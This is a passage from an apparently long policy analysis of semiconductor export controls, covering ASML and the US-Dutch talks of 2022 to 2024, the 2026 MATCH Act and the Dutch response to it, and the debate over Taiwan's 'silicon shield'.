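If Washington withheld American parts to force allies to resume deliveries, it would prolong the shortage, because ASML can't finish EUV machines without the light sources from San Diego. American chipmakers would suffer too. Liang and Wang (2026), in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*, report industry figures showing that companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan provide 95% of the roughly $27 billion of equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy each year, but that only 68% of the total is made in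 those regions.

An ally's refusal to supply China is worth less in a negotiation if Washington can impose much of that refusal itself, although Washington may still offer something to avoid a quarrel and get better enforcement. The ally's continued supply to the United States should be worth more, because American law has no direct substitute for it.

A promise to forgo frontier AI gives an ally less leverage than either. An ally needs advanced processors to build frontier models, and Washington already claims authority over those processors wherever they go. It could deny them to an ally without offering anything in return. That would damage the alliance and cost Nvidia sales, so Washington might still prefer a negotiated promise, but the ally would negotiate knowing that it could be denied the processors anyway.

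### Removing the American parts

The more often Washington uses these powers, the more reason companies have to avoid American technology. This has already happened in the satellite industry. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of parts covered by those rules, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. Some American parts in the satellites later turned out to be covered after all, which shows how hard it is to remove every such part.

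Most of the evidence on chips concerns Chinese buyers. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* distinguishes "designing out" American products (finding another supplier) from "designing around" them (inventing a different technology). It finds that US export controls had a small effect on the revenue of US chipmakers and a larger effect on that of US toolmakers, and predicts that the effect will grow. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls greatly accelerated Chinese efforts to replace American tools, partly with tools from third countries. If so, firms in allied countries get some of the business that Washington denies American firms.

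The counter-argument is that China would have replaced foreign tools anyway. BIS notes that Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against judging the controls by anecdote and compares the case with electric cars. Tesla could sell and manufacture in China, yet Chinese companies hired away many of its trained staff and became formidable competitors. Both arguments could be right if Chinese policy was already to replace foreign tools and American controls sped up the process. The effect also seems to vary by product. CSIS's companion report on design software treats replacement as a smaller threat in that field than staffing and enforcement problems.

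Evidence about allied companies is thinner and mixed. *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two Korean companies began testing etching equipment from the Chinese firm AMEC about two years earlier, for possible use in their Chinese plants, where American licences determine what they can install. A month before that report, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) described the same companies replacing some Chinese tools with Korean, American and other ones. Perhaps they are preparing for American restrictions both on what they can bring into China and on Chinese equipment in their supply chains.

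The design of the rules also affects how much a manufacturer gains by removing American parts. Under a 25% threshold, a manufacturer whose machine is 30% American can escape US control by replacing a few parts. Under the December 2024 rule, replacing most of the American parts achieves nothing if the machine still contains a single chip from a factory with American tools. This discourages small substitutions, but a company determined to escape has to find new suppliers for its suppliers. ASML would have to replace the San Diego light source and then find chips made without American tools, which hardly anyone outside China is trying to produce.

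## The Netherlands and ASML in the export control talks of 2022 to 2024

American officials could have used these rules in 2022 to stop ASML from selling its better DUV machines to China, but they chose to negotiate with the Dutch government. The two countries' controls did not match until September 2024. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write in a law journal that ASML's machines give Europe "great leverage". Dylan, who interviewed former officials from both governments, concluded that the machines alone had given the Dutch very little leverage.

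### Why ASML has no rival in EUV

The laser in an EUV machine strikes each droplet of tin twice, heating it to about 220,000°C so that it gives off EUV light. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts, according to Dylan. An ordinary EUV machine costs €160 million to €180 million, and the newest type, which prints finer patterns, costs almost half a billion, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

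ASML owes its monopoly partly to American decisions. In 1996 Congress cut the Energy Department's funding for EUV research, and Intel stepped in with a research consortium. ASML and Zeiss formed their own in 1998, and the two groups merged in 1999. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, while ASML received a licence to manufacture EUV machines. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading US lithography company, and became the only company in the industry with access to the American patents.

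A newcomer would also lack the hands-on skills of ASML's engineers, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source. Besides nanoimprint, researchers have proposed writing patterns with many electron beams or using materials that arrange themselves into patterns, but neither method has replaced EUV. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* argues that chokepoints rarely last because cutting off buyers encourages them to find substitutes. But it acknowledges that ASML's machines may be the hardest technology to replace.

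ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Energy Department. It depends on San Diego for light sources and on a subsidiary in San Jose for the electron-beam tools that find defects at EUV scale. Its largest research site outside Europe is Silicon Valley Group's old campus in Wilton, Connecticut. According to Tech Policy Press, less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe. If the Dutch government stopped exports, it would therefore stop nearly all of the company's business.

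### The EUV machine that never reached China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the American campaign against the sale. The Commerce Department audited the machine, but one of Reuters' sources said its American content was below the 25% threshold.

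American officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch. They held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, still credits the first Trump administration with successfully pressing the Dutch.

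Washington had no direct legal means of blocking this sale, so US export law cannot explain why the Dutch gave way. They may have shared the American worry about China, or thought one machine was not worth a quarrel with their main protector. Reuters does not mention the Dutch asking for anything in return. ASML could still sell DUV machines to China, and expected its sales there to grow in 2020.

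### From the October 2022 controls to Dutch alignment

By 2022 Washington also wanted to restrict DUV immersion machines. Chipmakers can use these machines to produce fairly advanced chips without EUV by printing, coating and etching the same layer several times. Dutch officials had long worried that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese companies do this. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and then urged its allies to adopt equivalent controls.

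That November, Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said the United States could not simply impose changes on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too". During the *Vragenuur* (question time) in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, on 22 November, a member asked her whether the Netherlands should negotiate through the EU. She replied that she feared a joint European negotiation might end with DUV technology being given away to the Americans. She said that export licensing was a national power, and that Germany contributed to ASML's machines but did not have the technology itself.

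Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, see the United States' need for Dutch cooperation as a source of European leverage. Tech Policy Press objects that the United States prefers to deal with one government at a time. The Dutch also preferred one-on-one talks in this case.

President Biden raised the DUV machines with Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an understanding with the Dutch that neither government published. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* suggests that all parties, including Japan, kept quiet hoping to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

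Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls to parliament on 8 March in the government's letter *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). The government would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia was a member and could block the proposal. It therefore published a national list on 30 June, which took effect on 1 September.

The list covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how far each new pattern is out of line with the last one, so a lower number is better. The limit applied to ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* said the company did not expect a material effect on its finances.

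In October 2023 the United States applied its zero threshold for American content to machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. This covered the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which the Dutch had chosen not to control.

Dutch members of parliament were angry. One complained in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* on 24 October that a single American screw now gave Washington a veto, and another asked what countermeasures the government would take. Schreinemacher replied that Washington had told her about the rule only in outline, but that it was entitled to act on its own view of its security. She rejected using the EU's anti-coercion instrument. She also doubted that the Netherlands should seek reciprocity, because it did not want its own export rules to apply abroad.

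The Netherlands added the same machines to its own list in September 2024. This lifted the American licence requirement, so ASML would now apply to The Hague instead, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that she had made the decision "for reasons of security".

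*Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Era of Great Power Competition*, an academic case study, treats this as evidence that the Netherlands kept control of its own decisions. The Dutch did decide on individual licences, but they recovered the power to issue them by adopting the American definition of what needed a licence.

The Dutch resisted US pressure over servicing for longer. Fortune's *U.S. widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported in April that Washington wanted ASML to stop servicing some machines it had already sold to Chinese companies. Without servicing, some Chinese factories might have had to shut down within weeks or months, according to *Managing Dual-Use Technology*. The Dutch did not impose a general ban and kept deciding on servicing case by case.

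### What the former officials said

Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, spent a few weeks researching the talks and interviewing senior former officials involved in them. The study classified their answers on whether the Netherlands would have imposed its DUV controls on the same timeline without American pressure. It also recorded which sources of Dutch leverage they named, and which reasons they gave for not applying the foreign direct product rule to ASML sooner. The study counted a reason if it came up at least once in an interview.

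The answers suggested that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. One former US official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". Dutch ministers always described the controls as their own security decision, and the government had adopted a framework for chip exports in December 2020, before these talks. But Dutch policy on China had focused on reducing dependence on Chinese imports. Rutte's successor, Dick Schoof, said in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard".

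Former US officials mostly cited the importance of alliances when asked why Washington had held off on using the foreign direct product rule. Biden had promised to repair alliances, and Sullivan has said publicly that the administration's approach was to work with allies rather than coerce them. Some officials also worried that foreign companies would remove American parts from their products. None of the former officials mentioned Dutch retaliation as a reason to wait. One called the rule a "pistol on the table", and several regretted not moving faster.

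This is the best direct evidence on whether ASML gave the Dutch leverage, but it is thin. Dylan's post previews a forthcoming paper and omits the number of participants. Every quoted person whose nationality it gives is American. Former officials may also remember themselves as less constrained than they were, particularly after ASML's 2023 sales to China made their patience look like a mistake. Counting whether a reason came up is also a poor measure of how much it mattered at the time.

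Still, if fear of Dutch retaliation had shaped American policy, at least one of the former US officials interviewed would probably have remembered and mentioned it. A more serious problem is that the talks took place under a president who valued alliances highly. The interviews can't show whether the Dutch would have threatened to retaliate against a harsher American policy, because the Dutch never faced one.

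### Concessions or a timetable

The October 2022 controls look at first like a concession to the Dutch. They disadvantaged American toolmakers, Lam Research most of all, and addressed a long-standing Dutch concern about deposition and etching tools. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said at the time that allies had kept asking the United States to have "skin in the game", and he called the controls a "down payment". One of Dylan's interviewees described them as a bet that the Dutch would then agree fairly quickly.

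The Dutch also seem to have gained time. The government published its controls five months after the January understanding, and in September 2023 it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. Reports suggest that 21 DUV machines went to China in October and 16 in November. Even the zero threshold helped the Dutch, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them to act.

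Interviewees attributed Dutch influence to several things besides ASML. They praised a small group of Dutch officials who could argue technical points with the Americans, and they mentioned the personal attention of Rutte and his security adviser, Geoffrey van Leeuwen. The government and ASML also worked closely and sometimes joined calls with the Americans together.

Dylan finds the case against Dutch leverage stronger. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the whole timetable in January 2023, so they had planned for the months that followed, but not for the continued shipments. In November 2023, after US officials learned how many machines were going to China, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. Rutte reportedly reprimanded him the same month.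 By 1 January 2024 the Dutch government had partially revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and 2100i, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

One US official recalled that Wennink had responded to American criticism by blaming the Dutch government, which had itself been surprised by the scale of the sales. This suggests that ASML used its licences to the full while neither government was watching closely, and makes it hard to treat the shipments as something The Hague had won in negotiation.

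The October 2022 controls are harder to judge. *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes the White House acting before its allies had agreed, knowing that American companies would suffer. This is consistent with a government that would have acted regardless of its allies. But Dutch complaints may have affected which tools it restricted or how soon, and the interviews do not show whether they did.

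The United States did wait a year before extending its rules to more of ASML's DUV machines, and the company earned a great deal in the meantime. If the former officials are right, the Biden administration waited because it did not want to coerce the Dutch, who were allies. West Germany was in a similar position in the 1970s, when its importance to NATO protected it from harsher US pressure over its nuclear deal with Brazil.

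Dylan explains why ASML was a weak bargaining tool using the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the power to shape the framework within which others have to act. In the chip industry, that power rests largely on American dominance of design. The Dutch could have seriously hurt the United States by holding back EUV machines, but only by sacrificing ASML's business. Washington could then have retaliated through finance or security. Several interviewees found it hard to imagine the Dutch taking that risk.

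The Netherlands clearly met the first of Dylan's three conditions, because it had an asset the United States could not replace. It might even have met the second, since a long halt in EUV deliveries would eventually have held back the whole American AI industry. It did not meet the third, because it could not have withstood American escalation.

### ASML's sales to China

ASML sold more to China as the controls tightened:

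| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of ASML's sales | 14% | 29% | 41% |
| China's share of DUV immersion sales | 26% | 45% | 70% |

China's 41% share in 2024 covers machine sales but not servicing, and heise online puts its value at about €8.9 billion. If the 2023 share was calculated the same way, it was worth about €6.4 billion of the €21.9 billion in machine sales reported in ASML's *Financial performance*, and Chinese sales rose by roughly 40% in 2024. Early that year, the company had expected export restrictions to reduce them by 10% to 15%, according to TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024).

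Some of this growth had little to do with the talks. ASML told investors that over the previous two years its Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered, and that it could fill those orders in 2023 because other customers had postponed theirs. It said the machines were for less advanced chips. Chinese companies also had a reason to buy before the rules tightened further.

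ASML's revenue from China grew quickly during the talks, so by the end of 2024 the Dutch had given up possible sales, but existing sales had not yet fallen. Bond University's claim that the Netherlands has lost billions of dollars in sales may be right if it counts the EUV machines ASML could have sold to China.

### What the Netherlands asked for

The clearest public statement of Dutch aims is Schreinemacher's letter to parliament of 1 December 2022 (Dutch government, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2022). Her government mainly wanted clarity for Dutch companies about the new American rules. It was also discussing with Washington how to limit unforeseen effects on the "level playing field", meaning that Dutch companies should not bear more of the cost than their competitors.

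The March 2023 letter also said that the controls should be as precise as possible and that companies needed time to adapt. *Managing Dual-Use Technology* reports that the Dutch also insisted that the restrictions not worsen the global chip shortage. These requests concerned the terms on which ASML would lose business. The Dutch got a narrow first list, time to prepare for it, and American controls on American companies, but not lasting clarity. Washington changed the rules again seven weeks after the Dutch list took effect.

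Access to American AI is not among the requests in either letter or in the parliamentary debates, and Dylan's interviewees do not mention it. The 2022 letter mentions AI only as one use of the chips that Washington was restricting. The Dutch may still have asked for access privately, since the talks were confidential, the letter had a secret annex, and nobody has published the January 2023 understanding.

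It is unlikely, though, because the Dutch had little reason to make one. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before Schreinemacher sent her letter, and Washington was not restricting Dutch access to American models. The Americans brought AI into the talks. Estevez later recalled that the sales pitch to the Dutch and the Japanese was "Artificial intelligence is the future", and that "they bought that".

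## The MATCH Act of 2026 and the Dutch response

The Biden administration had kept the foreign direct product rule in reserve while it negotiated over ASML. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would set a date for using it. Allies that make chip tools would have a few months to match American restrictions on China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself.

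The Dutch government has publicly opposed the bill, which is some evidence of how it responds to a harsher American policy than the one Dylan studied.

### What the bill would restrict

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers all DUV immersion machines and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. It also covers other chipmaking equipment that China and three other "countries of concern" cannot yet make. They count as able to make a tool only if one of them can match the market leader's quality and produce enough to meet 75% of the four countries' combined demand.

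Under the bill, anyone shipping these machines to China would need a licence, and the policy would be to refuse it. The Netherlands already requires licences for the immersion machines on its list, but it decides case by case. The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung.

A stricter ban would apply to certain factories, including Chinese plants that make advanced chips and any plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. It would block any item that US export law can cover, even if the law applies only because of a single chip inside the item.

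Servicing would also need a licence, again with a policy of refusal. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repairs, software updates, training and advice over the phone. ASML has more than 300 machines in China, so this provision would affect factories that already have all the equipment they need.

### The 150 days

Under the Senate text, the Commerce and State Departments would immediately start talks with allies and would list the equipment and factories within 60 days. Within 150 days, they would have to certify that each ally had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was already changing its rules.

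If diplomacy failed, Commerce would have to claim jurisdiction over that ally's machines. It could do this directly, or it could restrict the use of American components. For example, it might allow ASML to export its San Diego light sources only for machines not going to China.

An ally that adopted matching controls later could get the American ones lifted, but the Commerce Department would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own. The Netherlands regained its licensing power in 2024 by adopting an American definition. Under the MATCH Act, it would also have to reach the same decision as the United States on nearly every license application.

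The House has a softer version, which its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered as the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) for a committee meeting on 22 April.

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licence applications | Refused | Refused unless there is a strong reason to approve |
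| Expiry | None | After five years |

An ally could therefore hold out for at most 240 days under the Senate text and 300 under the House one.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) announced that the committee had advanced the bill. By November its supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Digitimes report. This would improve the bill's chances because Congress passes a defence act every year. Negotiations were continuing in late November, and the bill had not become law by 4 December.

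### The argument for forcing allies to align

The sponsors mainly worry that China has made good use of the machines it can still buy. When the Dutch blocked the EUV sale in 2019, Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which summarises a report in the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Chinese companies have used the machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

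FDD Action's *H.R. 8170 / S. 4281, Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), a Washington advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, presents it as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. The Senate text also calls for a "level global playing field", the phrase Dutch ministers used in 2022 when they worried about ASML's competitors. American toolmakers have the same complaint about their foreign rivals, which can sell to some Chinese factories that they can't.

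Some advocates of tighter controls emphasise cooperation over compulsion. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners. The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement, including "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable route. It offers no incentives, but requires officials to brief Congress on possible ones within 90 days.

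Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that without these tools China could not make its own chips, probably for years. That seems to overstate what the bill would do. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a ban on new sales would take a long time to hurt them. The servicing ban would work faster. The same article estimates that the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, although critics think Chinese engineers could learn to maintain and copy the machines.

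John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that the bill would protect ASML in the long run because Beijing would otherwise use ASML's machines to build an industry that pushes the company out of the market. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects a ban to make Chinese companies develop their own tools sooner. Both men assume that China wants to replace ASML, but they disagree about whether selling to China delays or hastens that, and the evidence from earlier controls is inconclusive.

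### The Dutch objections and the $9 billion estimate

The Dutch government objects mainly to who would decide on the export restrictions. In NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026), trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma says that export controls work best when countries cooperate "out of conviction". He said the matter was for the Netherlands to decide because it concerned the core of the Dutch economy. Dutch critics of the bill also point to the Nvidia sales that Washington allows in China.

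Published estimates of the commercial stakes differ in what they count. IO+ reports a usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which includes only servicing revenue, and a figure from critics of up to $9 billion, which includes all of ASML's sales in China.

The $9 billion figure is about right for ASML's annual sales in China. NL Times gives €27 billion over three years, an average of €9 billion. China accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, well above $9 billion at any recent exchange rate. The Chinese summary puts the share at about 20% for 2026. At $1.15 to the euro, that share would equal $9 billion if ASML's revenue rose by about a fifth from 2025, to €39 billion.

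$9 billion is an upper limit on what the bill would cost ASML. Foreign-owned factories in China could keep buying, and some Chinese companies might still get older types of machine. ASML could also sell some of the machines to other customers, the reverse of what it did in 2023.

Dassen's estimate falls between the other two. IO+ reports that he expected a full servicing ban to cut revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. On 2025 figures, ASML would lose €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion in revenue, several times the usual estimate for servicing. He was probably including lost sales of machines that Chinese customers would no longer buy if ASML couldn't maintain them. If so, his estimate is the most useful of the three.

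### From ministerial visits to open letters

Dutch ministers began by visiting Washington in the spring and again in June, when Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The June meeting came at a bad time, because Bloomberg had reported the week before that Lutnick accused ASML of getting around the existing controls and letting one of its most sophisticated machines reach China, an accusation ASML denied.

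In September Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). His government's tone hardened in November, when the foreign ministry told POLITICO that measures reaching beyond American borders were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Around the same time the cabinet took its case to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*.

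Parliament then wrote directly to Congress, an unusual step according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). The members' main argument was that the bill would weaken the technological lead Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December Jetten said the cabinet would send its own letter. He called the bill exceptionally unwise and said several European countries wanted to act together, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

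### EUV machines and the Anti-Coercion Instrument

No Dutch official appears to have publicly threatened to withhold EUV machines from American customers or to stop servicing the ones they have. Officials may have raised the possibility privately, but their public campaign has relied on persuasion. Dutch critics complain that the government has yielded to pressure from Washington for years despite holding Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage.

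The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law adopted in 2023, covers cases in which another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit, since it would restrict Dutch trade unless the Netherlands changed its export rules.

The European Commission would investigate, normally for up to four months, and member states would then vote by qualified majority on whether the American measures amounted to coercion. If talks with Washington failed, the EU could impose tariffs, shut American companies out of public contracts, or limit their investments and services. It could also restrict exports, including those of goods already under export control, so in principle it could restrict exports of lithography machines.

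Washington would have a reasonable defence if the EU used the instrument. The EU has to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it tried in good faith to settle the matter, and the MATCH Act requires months of diplomacy before any penalty. The Dutch would also face a risk, because a qualified majority could overrule The Hague on how to use ASML's machines. Schreinemacher had worried about joint European talks for a similar reason and rejected using the instrument in 2023. Jetten did not mention it in his reported remarks on 4 December.

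### Chinese retaliation and Nexperia

The Dutch also have to consider what China would do if they complied. In 2026 Beijing adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore face a penalty in China for cancelling a service contract and one in the United States for honouring it. China might also cut exports of critical raw materials further.

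The Netherlands learned in 2025 how quickly Chinese retaliation can work. On 29 September, a new US rule extended restrictions to companies owned by Entity List firms, including Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips that belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. The next day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, citing fears that its technology and production would leave Europe. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, though court documents showed that US officials had earlier told it Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave.

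China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. The chips are cheap, but carmakers could not quickly qualify replacements. Within weeks, Honda had cut production in North America. China began allowing exports again after a truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

Nexperia's chips were a better chokepoint for immediate pressure than EUV machines would be, because factories use up chips every day. The Dutch helped settle the crisis, but much of the relief came from a bargain between the United States and China.

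### Whether opposition has changed the bill

The House substitute is the most plausible example of successful Dutch pressure. It appeared less than three weeks after the bill's introduction, gave allies 90 more days and provided for the law to expire. Dutch objections may have contributed to these changes, but American companies and officials could have wanted them too, and the reasons for them are not in the public record. The Dutch government made its most forceful statements seven months later, and they had produced no visible concession by 4 December.

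Events in Washington that the Dutch can do little about may matter more. Stanciuc writes that support for the MATCH Act grew after news reports linked a former Nvidia chief executive to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

In the quieter talks of 2022 to 2024, the Dutch negotiated with US officials who could accept a narrower list or a later start date. The MATCH Act would take much of that discretion away from the Commerce Department. It therefore makes sense for the Dutch to write to Congress, but its members have less to lose than a president from a dispute with the Dutch government.

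As in the earlier talks, the Dutch government has tried to limit ASML's losses and has not publicly asked for anything new in return. The Senate bill gives it an opportunity to ask, because the bill directs officials to consider what incentives might persuade an ally to align. The government has perhaps held back because making demands would weaken its argument that the decision belongs to the Netherlands.

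## Taiwan, TSMC and the silicon shield

Taiwan hopes its chip industry can help prevent a war, whereas the Dutch government has been arguing with Washington mainly about export revenue and who controls it. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force, and no treaty has obliged the United States to defend the island since 1980. The "silicon shield" is the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan from attack.

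People who use the phrase "silicon shield" often conflate the claim that chips deter China, because a war would stop production, with the claim that chips give Taipei bargaining power in Washington. Either could be true without the other. Beijing might fear the economic damage of a war even if Taiwan got nothing from the Americans, and Taipei might win a lower tariff without making Beijing any more cautious.

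### From computer parts to AI

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term in a newspaper article in 2000 and in the book *Silicon Shield* the next year. Taiwanese companies made much of the world's computer hardware at the time, and Addison compared this supply to the Persian Gulf oil that the United States had gone to war to protect in 1991. He argued that China would hold back from attacking Taiwan largely because it expected the Americans to fight for their hardware supplies.

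In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase more loosely, calling the semiconductor industry a "silicon shield" that Taiwan could use to protect itself and others when authoritarian governments tried to disrupt supply chains. This is a claim about economic pressure, and is much weaker than saying that chips would prevent an invasion.

American writers were also starting to treat the dependence as a danger to the United States. In *Silicon Triangle*, a report from the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society, Schell (2023) describes American industry as increasingly vulnerable and says Taiwan has a monopoly on high-end logic chips. In *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that if China took Taiwan, it could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. This reverses Addison's argument,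 because American dependence becomes a reason for China to attack.

### Who would lose if production stopped

Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war over Taiwan could cost $10 trillion, about 10% of world output in 2024. Bloomberg estimated that Taiwan would lose 40% of its GDP in the first year, China nearly 17% and the United States nearly 7%. The estimate covers sanctions, lost trade and financial panic as well as lost chip supplies, so much of the cost would arise even if Taiwan made no chips.

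Considering advanced chips alone, the United States has more to lose than China. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip. Chinese companies have already lost much of their legal access to this production. Huawei lost access in 2020, and buyers of AI processors began losing it in 2022. Chinese regulators are now considering a proposal to stop companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries.

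Losing Taiwan's ordinary chips would still hurt China, which puts them in the electronics it assembles for export. But each new American export control has left China with fewer advanced Taiwanese chips to lose, and the threat of losing those was supposed to be the strongest part of the deterrent.

Taiwan would lose the most. Iannone (2026), in *Taiwan’s ‘AI shield’ needs ASEAN*, reports that the government expected growth of 9.64% in 2026 and that AI servers were set to make up two-fifths of exports. He points out that this growth depends on the spending plans of a few American cloud companies, so Taiwan has also become more dependent on the United States.

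### Whether the loss would deter Beijing

According to Brookings (2026), the Chinese Communist Party has always seen Taiwan mainly as a question of sovereignty and the regime's legitimacy. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Sherry Hsiao agrees that Beijing wants unification whatever the island's economic value. She adds that if Xi Jinping wanted Taiwan for its chip plants, China would hardly be trying to do without them.

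This is good evidence that chips are not why China wants Taiwan, but weaker evidence on whether the damage from a war would deter China. A government can want something for political reasons and still decide that fighting for it would do too much damage, particularly if a deep recession would threaten its own hold on power.

Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who now runs Palantir's defence business, thinks AI also gives China a reason not to wait. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that Newtalk summarised in September 2026, he imagines China blockading Taiwan in 2028 and then invading, which halts frontier AI development and freezes data-centre construction in the United States. Gallagher argues that if President Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins everything, seizing Taiwan becomes a gamble too attractive for Xi to turn down.

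The scenario depends heavily on that "if", and Gallagher offers little evidence of what Xi believes. A Chinese leader who expected to close a gap of several months by ordinary means would have much less reason to risk a war. Still, Gallagher identifies a weakness in the shield, because the attacker in this scenario would gain from the loss that is meant to deter him.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) makes the best recent case for deterrence. In their study of trade and military conflict, Pham and Scholten find that the type of goods countries trade matters more than the amount. Russia could hope to capture Ukraine's gas and farmland intact, but China could not capture TSMC's production in the same way, because the plants need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. They concede that TSMC would be a reason to invade if it were self-contained, and argue that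 the whole production network deters China, not just TSMC.

This convincingly rebuts the view that China would invade to get the factories, but not Gallagher's view that Xi only needs the Americans to lose them. Pham and Scholten also discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. American export controls have given Chinese leaders good reason to expect that it won't.

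### The "broken nest" proposal

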